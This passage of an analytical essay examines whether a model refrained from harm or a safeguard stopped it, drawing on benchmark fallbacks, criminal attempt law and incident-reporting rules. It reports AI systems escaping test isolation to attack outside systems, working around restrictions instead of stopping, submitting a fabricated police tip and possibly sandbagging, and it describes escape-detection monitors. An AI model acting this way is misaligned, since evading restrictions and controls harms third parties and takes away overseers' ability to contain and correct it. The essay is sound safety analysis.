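At launch, a fallback was easier to miss. Bricken and colleagues called a retry before any streamed output "invisible" because no event in the stream marked it. In Anthropic's current version, such a response begins with a marker that names both models.

### Answers that Anthropic weakened without notice

When Fable 5's original safeguards detected work on frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them, Fable 5 still answered, but the safeguards made its answer less useful without telling the user. The programmer Willison (2026) reproduced the original system card passage, which gave prompt modification, steering vectors and a light form of fine-tuning as examples of how this could work.

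Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic estimated the restriction would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected within hours of the release, and the company reversed the policy by the next day. Willison (2026) quotes its explanation in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic said that visible safeguards take time to build because people can probe them, so they have to be robust, and that it could target hidden ones more narrowly and release them quickly with few false positives. It called the choice to hide them "the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and said that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8.

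A weakened answer fits none of the five cases, because no layer stops anything and the model doesn't clearly hold back. Whether the model refrained from giving its best answer depends on the method:

- A modified prompt might instruct the model to be less helpful. If the model understood the instruction and followed it, it held something back on purpose, which is close to refraining.
- A steering vector changes the model's activations directly and gives it no instruction to follow. The model might try its best and do badly, like a chess player whose drink somebody has spiked. She hasn't refrained from winning.
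- Fine-tuning changes some of the weights or adds new ones, so a slightly different model answers the request. That model may simply be worse at the task.

Goldman wrote that Fable 5 would "quietly downgrade its own responses", which best fits a safeguard that modifies the prompt. According to the revised system card, however, the original safeguards changed the model's capabilities while it ran, and early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress. Anthropic found no increase in apparent distress with the version it launched. Still, the reasoning failures sound more like outside interference with the model's abilities than a decision by the model to hold back.

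Deliberately weakened answers would also have been very hard to count. A developer can search a log for blocks and fallbacks, but a weakened answer looks like any other.

### How testers scored the blocks

Fable 5's classifiers flagged many ordinary science questions, so testers had to decide how to score the unanswered ones. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, compares several testers' approaches.

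The testing company Vals AI reported the largest difference, on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5's classifiers had blocked, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when every block counted as a failure. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the company used Opus 4.8 as a fallback because of the high rate of refusals, and lists GPQA among the benchmarks this mainly affected.

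If the two scores come from the same answers, they also give a range for the share of questions that the classifiers blocked. The difference between the scores, 37.62 percentage points, is the share that Opus 4.8 answered correctly after a block. Another 6.82% of the answers were wrong, and Opus 4.8 could have given none, some or all of those too. The classifiers therefore blocked between 37.62% and 44.44% (37.62 + 6.82) of the questions.

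Mythos 5 shows what the model would have done without Fable 5's classifiers. In Anthropic's own test, it scored 94.1% on the same benchmark, so it refused at most 5.9% of the questions, and probably fewer, since some of its failures were presumably wrong answers. The model would therefore have answered most of the questions that the classifiers blocked. As with the filtered EnigmaForge problems, the blocks don't show that the model chose not to answer or didn't know the answer.

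Vals AI published both kinds of score when it tested the next version, in Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). On a benchmark called SRE Bench, 195 of 262 tasks involved a fallback. The score was 22.90% with those tasks included and 10.69% with all of them counted as failures. These percentages correspond to 60 and 28 completed tasks, which makes it possible to calculate a third score:

| Scoring rule | Tasks completed | Score |
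|---|---|---|
| Count every task, whichever model finished it | 60 of 262 | 22.9% |
| Count tasks with a fallback as failures | 28 of 262 | 10.7% |
| Leave out tasks with a fallback | 28 of 67 | 41.8% |

The top row is the most useful for a customer who plans to use fallback, and the middle row for one who doesn't. The bottom row comes closest to measuring the model, but the 67 tasks are not a random sample. They may have been easier than the rest, or less similar to what the classifiers look for.

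Artificial Analysis (2026) kept the fallback answers in its overall score and reported that about 8% of tasks had involved one. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported the results separately. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed by itself and 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 had taken over. The testers had to search the logs to find the latter, because Claude Code recorded the change of model there and not in the answer.

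Anthropic also recorded blocks in more than one way. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, it included fallback answers in Fable 5's score, which was 84.3% with a fallback in 20.9% of attempts. Mythos 5 scored 88%. On ProgramBench, where the task is to rebuild a program from its compiled form, Anthropic published no separate score for Fable 5 because the cybersecurity classifiers block that kind of work.

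Testers can sometimes infer which layer blocked a request. LatchBio found that most refusals on its biosecurity benchmarks arrived almost instantly, which suggests that they came from an input classifier. On its other benchmarks, most refusals came later. LatchBio also ran Fable 5.1 with two harnesses (the software that passes tasks and tools to a model). On one benchmark, 49.3% of attempts ended in a refusal with one harness and 16.8% with the other. The weights were the same, so a refusal rate from a single harness is weak evidence of how cautious the model is. The difference could come from the classifiers, from the model's behaviour under different instructions, or from both.

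### The same result from a weaker model

A safety record may not show whether the model refrained or a gate blocked its action. Suppose an agent has 1,000 chances to take a harmful action, such as when users make vague requests to clean up branches. The model refrains in 900 cases and issues a harmful command in the other 100. If the gate misses 17% of such commands, as auto mode's classifier did in Anthropic's March test, it stops 83 and lets 17 through. The system then avoids harm in 983 cases, including 83 in which the model did not refrain.

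If h is the share of openings in which the model holds back and m is the share of commands that the gate misses, then

harmful actions = 1,000 × (1 − h) × m.

Many combinations of h and m give the same 17 harmful actions. For example, a weaker model that held back only half the time would issue 500 commands, and a gate that missed 3.4% of them would let 17 through. A very careful model could get the same result with no gate.

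| | Careful model, ordinary gate | Weaker model, better gate | Very careful model, no gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model holds back | 900 | 500 | 983 |
| Model tries | 100 | 500 | 17 |
| Gate stops | 83 | 483 | – |
| Harm avoided | 983 | 983 | 983 |
| Harmful actions if the user turns the gate off | 100 | 500 | 17 |
| Harmful actions if planted text makes the model try every time | 170 | 34 | 1,000 |

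A company that reported only the 983 would make the three systems look equally safe. The system with the weaker model is the most dangerous when somebody turns the gate off, but it does best when planted text hijacks the model. The system with no gate does worst after a hijacking, even though it has the best model.

The table applies one miss rate to every model, but a gate may miss a larger share of some models' commands than of others'. A careful model might attempt only the ambiguous commands that a classifier also gets wrong, whereas the extra attempts from a weaker model might be crude and easy to catch. A developer who changes the model therefore has to measure the gate's miss rate again.

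The first row would also be hard to fill in during real use. A gate can log every command it stops, and people may notice some of the harm that gets through. But nobody automatically records the times a model could have done something harmful and didn't. To count them, testers have to create the opportunities themselves, as Liu and colleagues did with their paired tasks.

Anthropic's labels would add to the problem if the 1,000 openings were dangerous questions and the gate were an output classifier. If the model refused 900 of the questions in ordinary text and the classifier cut off its responses to another 83, only those 83 responses would be marked "refusal" in the log, even though the model hadn't refused any of those 83 questions.

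## Responsibility for a blocked attempt in law and in incident reports

A burglar who turns back at a window out of shame may escape punishment, while one caught by a guard at the same window is guilty of attempted burglary, even though neither has stolen anything. Criminal lawyers have therefore long needed rules for distinguishing people who give up from people who are stopped. That difference can be lost in a log that records both as "refusal".

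### Attempted crimes

Many US states have based parts of their criminal law on the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962. Under section 5.01(1), a person attempts a crime if he means to commit it and either does the last thing he thinks it requires or takes a substantial step towards it. German law is similar. *Attempt (German penal code)* describes an attempt as an incomplete crime that someone began and intended to complete. Attempts at serious crimes are always punishable in Germany, but attempts at lesser crimes are punishable only if a specific provision makes them so.

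Suppose an employee, rather than the model, issues the command to delete the remote branches, knowing that colleagues use them and that nobody has authorised him to delete them. A gate blocks the command. He has done everything he thought the deletion required, so if the deletion would have been a crime, he has attempted that crime. In Germany, for example, deleting other people's data without authority is an offence, and so is attempting it. The block is not a defence, even if it was certain to happen, just as courts can convict a pickpocket who reaches into an empty pocket.

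If the employee honestly thought that "clean up old branches" covered the remote ones, he has not attempted a crime, because he did not mean to delete anything without permission. A blocked command is therefore weak evidence of criminal intent in a person, just as it is weak evidence of a model's reasons.

Lawyers have disagreed about whether attempt rules should focus on how dangerous the conduct was or how dangerous the person is. The Code's drafters chose the person, and *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code* quotes their commentary: "the proper focus of attention is the actor's disposition." They graded most attempts as seriously as the completed crime, whereas Cushman's participants gave less punishment when an attempt harmed nobody. On the drafters' view, it makes no difference that the gate worked, because a blocked command is as good a sign of the employee's disposition as one that got through.

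### Giving up after a denial

Section 5.01(4) of the Code provides a defence for a person who begins an attempt but then abandons it, or otherwise prevents the crime, in circumstances that show a "complete and voluntary renunciation of his criminal purpose". Under the Code's definitions, reproduced on the open casebook platform H2O, a renunciation is not voluntary if it is motivated even partly by new circumstances that make the crime harder or detection more likely. It is not complete if the person has only decided to wait for a better time or to move on to a similar target.

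If a gate blocks an employee's command and he then does nothing, he has no defence, because somebody else's software prevented the crime and he did not abandon the attempt.

If he gives up after reading the denial, the defence of renunciation depends on his motive. The denial is a new circumstance that makes the deletion harder, so if it was even part of his reason for giving up, his renunciation was not voluntary. If he also learned from the denial that the branches held a colleague's unmerged work, and felt ashamed, his shame could support the defence, because learning this doesn't make the deletion any harder. But he would have to separate his shame from the effect of the block. A court might also say that he had no effort left to abandon once the command had failed.

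New York's version, in FindLaw's *New York Consolidated Laws, Penal Law*, refers to a belief that such circumstances exist. A thief who flees because he mistakes a doorbell for an alarm has therefore not renounced voluntarily. The same would be true of an employee who gave up because he mistook a network fault for a block.

According to the Hawaii State Legislature's commentary on its renunciation rule, these conditions exist because the renunciation must indicate that the person is no longer a substantial danger to society. Someone who gives up only because of a guard may well try again when there is no guard. This reasoning applies to models better than the rest of the doctrine does. Seeing a model stop after a denial is useful evidence that it responds to denials, but doesn't establish what it would do without a gate.

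German law is more generous. Section 24 of the German Criminal Code, which the government site Gesetze im Internet publishes in English, exempts a person from punishment for an attempt if he voluntarily gives up the offence or prevents its completion. According to MTR Legal's *Withdrawal from Attempt*, the rule covers both uncompleted and completed attempts. The offender only has to stop if he thinks more is needed to complete the offence, but he has to prevent the result if he thinks he has already done enough.

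German courts also recognise failed attempts, in which the offender believes he can no longer succeed with the means at hand. He then has nothing to withdraw from. Under a well-known test proposed by the jurist Reinhard Frank, withdrawal is voluntary if the offender thinks "I could go on, but I don't want to" and involuntary if he thinks "I would like to go on, but I can't". This is close to the difference between the "I won't" and "I can't" refusals that Son and colleagues looked for inside models.

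| What the employee does after the block | Model Penal Code | German section 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because he sees no other way to delete the branches | No defence | No exemption: the attempt has failed |
| Sees another way, but fears that someone will now catch him | No defence | Perhaps exempt, if the decision was still freely his |
| Sees another way, but gives up out of remorse alone | May have a defence | Exempt, on the courts' view |

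German lawyers disagree about the case in the last row. Under the view that the courts follow, the blocked command and the commands the employee could still have issued belong to one attempt, so giving up exempts him from punishment for all of it. Under a rival view, each act that he thought sufficient counts separately, so his first command has failed for good and he has withdrawn only from the others.

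The rival view matches the earlier conclusion about the patrolman who fires, misses and lowers his gun. The courts' view has the practical advantage of giving an offender a reason to stop while the victim is still unharmed. But someone can accept that view as a rule about punishment and still deny that the offender refrained from the act he had already tried to commit.

### When one of several participants prevents the crime

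Under section 24(2), if several people take part in an attempt, anyone who voluntarily prevents the crime from being completed goes unpunished. Dropping out is not enough if the others complete the crime. If the crime fails for some other reason, or the others commit it without relying on that person's contribution, a serious and voluntary effort to prevent it is enough. Participants who did nothing to prevent the crime remain liable. Under the Model Penal Code, too, one person's renunciation does not protect an accomplice who did not join in it.

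Suppose two employees agree to delete the branches. Ruth writes and issues the command, but Omar changes his mind and cancels it before it runs. Under German law, Ruth is guilty of the attempt and Omar is not punished. If we put the model in Ruth's place and the gate in Omar's, the gate's block does not reduce the model's responsibility. The comparison also gives the gate too much credit, because Omar had joined the plan before he backed out, while the gate was never part of it and is more like a guard who was on duty all along.

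Section 24(1) exempts an arsonist who lights a fuse and then stamps it out, because he has prevented his own crime. Someone who thinks the whole system refrained could compare the model's command to lighting the fuse and the gate's block to stamping it out. This comparison assumes that the model and the gate are one agent, as the arsonist plainly is, but that is the point in dispute. The statute can't settle that point, because a court must know who the participants are before applying it.

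### Liability without a legal person

A more basic difference is that an AI model is not a legal person in the United States or Germany, so nobody can charge it with an attempt, and it faces no punishment that it could avoid by withdrawing. Legal duties fall on the developer that trains the model, the deployer that offers it to others and the user who gives it a task.

Blocking an AI's action sometimes has little effect on who is responsible. If a user tells an agent to destroy a rival's data, the user has attempted the crime through a tool, and is still guilty of the attempt if a gate blocks the agent.

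In the branch deletion, by contrast, the user made a vague request and meant no harm, and the developer did not want the branches deleted either. Neither intended a crime, so neither would be guilty of an attempt. A civil claim for negligence usually requires damage, and the gate prevented any. Nobody may therefore be liable when a gate blocks a command that goes beyond what the user wanted, although an employee who issued the same command with criminal intent would be.

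If the gate misses the command, the command does damage, and the injured colleague's lawyers can ask who failed to take reasonable care. The developer may have trained the model badly or built a weak gate, the deployer may have configured the gate wrongly, or the user may have switched it off. In practice, the legal questions are mostly about safeguards that were missing or failed.

### Taking away one's own barrier

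In his 1993 article *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawal of Aid*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan asks when someone who removes a barrier to harm kills the victims and when he only lets them die. In one of his cases, a Dutch boy holds his finger in a cracking dike for hours, gets bored and hungry, and leaves. The dike bursts and people drown. In another, an earthquake cracks a factory pipe, and a worker seals it to keep poison out of the water supply. A year later he removes the seal, and people die.

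McMahan holds that the boy lets the townspeople die but that the worker kills. Each removed a barrier he had provided himself, but the boy's barrier needed his continuing effort, whereas the worker's seal worked without further help from him. If a stranger had pulled the boy away from the dike, the stranger would have killed the townspeople, because the barrier was not the stranger's to withdraw.

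A company that stops running its classifier looks more like the boy, since the classifier has to evaluate each new command. An administrator who deletes a blocking rule from a project's settings looks more like the worker, because the rule would have kept working by itself. A user who switches off a gate the company provided removes someone else's barrier. He may be entitled to do so when only his own branches are at risk, but colleagues whose branches are also at risk have not given up their protection.

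However, the threats in McMahan's cases come from the sea and an earthquake, while an AI company supplies both the threat and the barrier. If the boy had drilled the hole in the dike himself, he could not excuse himself by saying that he had merely stopped helping. A model's developer is closer to that position, and has to answer for having put the model behind the barrier even if removing the barrier only lets harm happen.

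Between January and July 2026, Claude models broke into outside systems in four incidents during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the same evaluation partner had built all the tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. As is standard in such tests, Anthropic had left off the classifiers and monitoring that it uses in released products, though the models still had their safety training.

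Leaving the classifiers off made sense because they would have blocked the abilities that the tests were meant to measure. But it left isolation from the internet as almost the only protection for outsiders. Whoever deliberately removes one barrier has more reason to check that the other is working, and Anthropic and its partner share that responsibility here.

The misconfiguration explains why the models' commands reached real systems, but not why the models kept issuing them. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports a critic's complaint about a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the misconfiguration best explained the incidents, "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". The company later walked the letter back. In its September assessment, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

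Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier the company has since added to detect when a model aggressively probes or tries to escape a test environment, or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and immediately alerts a human. The model can't read a denial and give up, as it can with Claude Code's gate, so the classifier, not the model, ends any attempt it catches.

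### California's suit over missing safeguards

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The complaint, as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), alleges that about 700 autonomous agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days in July, after OpenAI failed to monitor its experiments properly and ignored warning signs. OpenAI had acknowledged in August that models in a security evaluation had bypassed the controls isolating them from the internet. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

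California claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about its safety practices. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, which under state law means an interference with rights shared by a community or a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports the state's argument that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. No court has ruled on these allegations.

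Neither claim requires proving that a model intended something. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta also dismissed talk of rogue AI systems and blamed a company culture that put growth ahead of safety.

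OpenAI has described the attack differently, as evidence that capable agents without proper safeguards can take "dangerous actions that no human directed". The two descriptions are compatible, because a company can be at fault for inadequate safeguards even if nobody directed the agent's actions.

OpenAI's spokesperson told CBS News that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major lab has identified. If the other labs did identify the problem, that may help OpenAI argue that its precautions matched those of its competitors, but it could also support the state's view that the danger was foreseeable.

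In its suit against OpenAI, California wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant, the return of improperly obtained money, and court orders. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to add monitoring and secure its testing environments. Such orders would make the company responsible for having a block in place, whatever the model is inclined to do.

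Blocked attempts matter if responsibility depends on what a company could foresee. Suppose a company's gate has stopped 83 attempts to delete shared data in a month. Nobody has suffered damage, but the company now knows that its model issues such commands, and it would find it harder to argue that the first successful deletion was unforeseeable. This also gives companies a reason not to keep good records of what their gates stop. A duty to report blocked attempts would reduce that temptation.

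### Whether anyone has to report a blocked attempt

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a 2024 paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), proposes defining an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harms include injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

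Under the OECD's definitions, a blocked deletion is at most a hazard. If the gate fails to block the command and a colleague loses valuable work, the deletion is an incident. The model issues the same command in both cases, so the distinction depends on the outcome.

The EU's AI Act sets a higher bar. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

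- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act uses this definition in its reporting duties for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models with systemic risk. A blocked attempt leads to none of these results, and most lost branches would not either, so the provider would not have to report them as serious incidents.

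A mistaken block could still qualify as a serious incident. If a gate wrongly stopped a command that would have kept a power station running, the resulting disruption might count, because the definition includes malfunctions and indirect effects. The provider might then have to report that block, even though it would never have to report the dangerous commands the gate stopped correctly.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, goes a little further by counting some behaviour as a critical safety incident even if it injures no one. The law's list of these incidents includes a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This provision is narrow, and it would not cover an overeager deletion.

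Companies can report more than the law requires, but the California complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing and had publicly disclosed only 27. IBTimes UK notes that OpenAI itself reported these incidents and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. The count includes only cases in which control failed. Nobody has published a matching count of attempts that controls stopped, which outsiders would need to estimate how often the models make such attempts.

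### A false tip that a spam filter caught

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published an account of unintended actions that Claude models had taken in tests and internal use. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The model was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It wrote in the site's form that it might have information and recalled seeing someone who matched the description.

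The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's description of the model's instructions, which barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and making destructive submissions, but "did not rule out form submissions". The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to homicide investigators, and officials did not explain why.

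In this case the model did what it set out to do, since it submitted the form and the police received it. The spam filter limited what happened next, so this was not a blocked attempt. If we describe the act as misleading the detectives, it failed, but there is no evidence that the model aimed to mislead them, and it may have treated the form as another exercise.

The filter also belonged to the police, so neither Claude nor Anthropic's product as a whole refrained from anything. An outsider blocked the attempt, as when an exchange rejects a trading firm's bad order. The Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) quotes a statement in which Philadelphia police wrote that their safeguards had limited the impact but "do not diminish the seriousness" of an AI system presenting invented information as though it came from a person with knowledge of a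 homicide.

The tip is probably not a serious incident under the EU's definition. Under the OECD's, it would be a hazard unless the work it caused the police counts as harm. Anthropic disclosed it anyway. It found the submission on 28 September, more than two months after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The police, who until then had not known that an AI wrote the tip, called the delay unacceptable. An outsider's filter is a poor substitute for the developer's own in this respect, because it does not alert the developer.

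Most of the behaviour in the October account took another form. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, quotes Anthropic's name for it, "persistence". If Claude can't do a task in the way it was told to, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping". Unlike a model that gives up once it is blocked, Claude is prevented from taking one action and treats the restriction as an obstacle to get past. The Model Penal Code would treat such a switch of method by a human offender as continuing the attempt.

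OpenAI also tests whether its agents bypass explicit denials, according to its *How we measure alignment*. The company found that models which often reason about what a test is looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. It had expected the reverse, since a model that recognises a test might behave better in it. Tests may therefore exaggerate how often a model persists after a warning. Still, models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, which suggests that the tests can at least rank them.

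Anthropic responded to its findings by cutting off internet access for all its internal tests. It said access would stay off until its monitoring could reliably catch such behaviour, and it changed its training to make the behaviour less likely. Only the change in training is meant to produce a model that refrains. If no false tips reach the police next year while access is still off, that will be weak evidence that the training worked, because the models could not have sent any.

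### Could not, was stopped, would not

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers August, separates these explanations in assessing the company's models. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably mitigate much of the harm from misalignment.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the report's section on misalignment (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). METR agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. The review was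 fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

Refraining requires ability, so a model that causes no catastrophe because it can't has not refrained from causing one. Similarly, a gate has prevented nothing if the model's attempts would have failed without it. The safety record is real, but on METR's reading, little of it is due to models refraining or gates blocking them.

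The three explanations also hold up differently as models improve. The earlier formula for harmful actions counted how often the model holds back, h, and how often the gate misses a command, m. We can add c, the share of attempts that the model has the skill to complete if nothing stops it:

harmful actions = 1,000 × (1 − h) × c × m.

Suppose a model refrains in 90% of 1,000 opportunities to cause harm, can complete only 2% of what it attempts, and faces a gate that misses 17% of harmful actions. The expected number of harmful actions is 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.17 = 0.34. If the next model has the same dispositions and faces the same gate but can complete half of what it attempts, the expected number is 8.5, or 25 times as many. These numbers are invented, and they probably overstate the gate's effectiveness, since a more skilled model may also be better at getting past it.

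| Why no harm occurred | What would show it | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| The model could not | It fails even when testers ask it to try its best | A more capable model |
| A barrier stopped it | Attempts appear in the gate's log | Someone removes the barrier or finds a gap in it |
| The model would not | It holds back in tests where it could succeed and expects no barrier | Retraining, planted text or an unfamiliar situation |

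The evidence in the first row also has a weakness, because a model could fail on purpose. The *Risk Report* treats this, called sandbagging, as a separate threat. A sandbagging model would have the ability but choose not to use it, so it would be refraining in the ordinary sense, though there would be nothing good about it.

### Relying on other safeguards

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants the model to behave and why. It states that Claude is not the only safeguard against misuse, because Anthropic and the businesses that deploy Claude often have independent safeguards, as does society more broadly. If a model believes this, a layer that can block its actions might seem to take over part of the model's responsibility.

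For some decisions, it is reasonable for a model to take other safeguards into account. Suppose a chemistry answer has a benefit of 1 to the people who ask for it, but a one in 1,000 chance of helping someone do harm of 2,000 on the same scale. The expected harm is 2, which exceeds the benefit, so the model should refuse. If other safeguards would stop 83% of the harmful uses, the expected harm falls to 0.34, which is less than the benefit, and the model should answer. A model that ignored those safeguards would turn away many honest people for little gain in safety.

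The model in this example is deciding whether an answer is acceptable, not attempting anything wrong, and it should consider the chance that somebody else will prevent misuse. The branch deletion is different because the user may not have authorised it, and the model could find out by asking a short question. The gate lowers the chance of damage, but it doesn't give the model a better reason to delete the branches. Similarly, an employee could not defend an unauthorised deletion by pointing out that the company keeps good backups.

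Other parts of the constitution support this reading. Under them, Claude should take special care with potentially destructive actions and recognise that the moment before such an action is often the best time to pause and ask. It is also better for Claude to report that it can't complete a task than to get around a safeguard. The passage about other safeguards is a reason to be less suspicious of users, but it would be a mistake to treat it as permission to leave caution to those safeguards.

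Reliance can also go wrong when it is mutual. If developers set a gate's threshold assuming the model will hold back in 90% of cases, but the model holds back in only half because it relies on the gate, harmful actions rise from 17 to 85 per 1,000 openings. Each component might look sensible to someone who assumed the other still worked as expected.

Under German case law, people who share a task, such as the members of a surgical team, may trust one another to be careful unless there are signs that someone isn't. But someone who is careless usually cannot escape blame by saying that he expected a colleague to catch the mistake. Keshet would deny that a model can be to blame, but developers could still use the rule as a standard for the behavior they train.

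The rule gives a mixed result for Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents. The testers had told the models that they had no internet access, so the models at first had good reason to think that their actions could not reach a real company. Once evidence to the contrary appeared, they were relying on a barrier that they had reason to doubt. Under the constitution, Claude should be especially careful before concluding that a situation is unreal, and should consider what would be at stake if it were real. The models did not take that care, and the isolation that was supposed to compensate for such a lapse was not in place.
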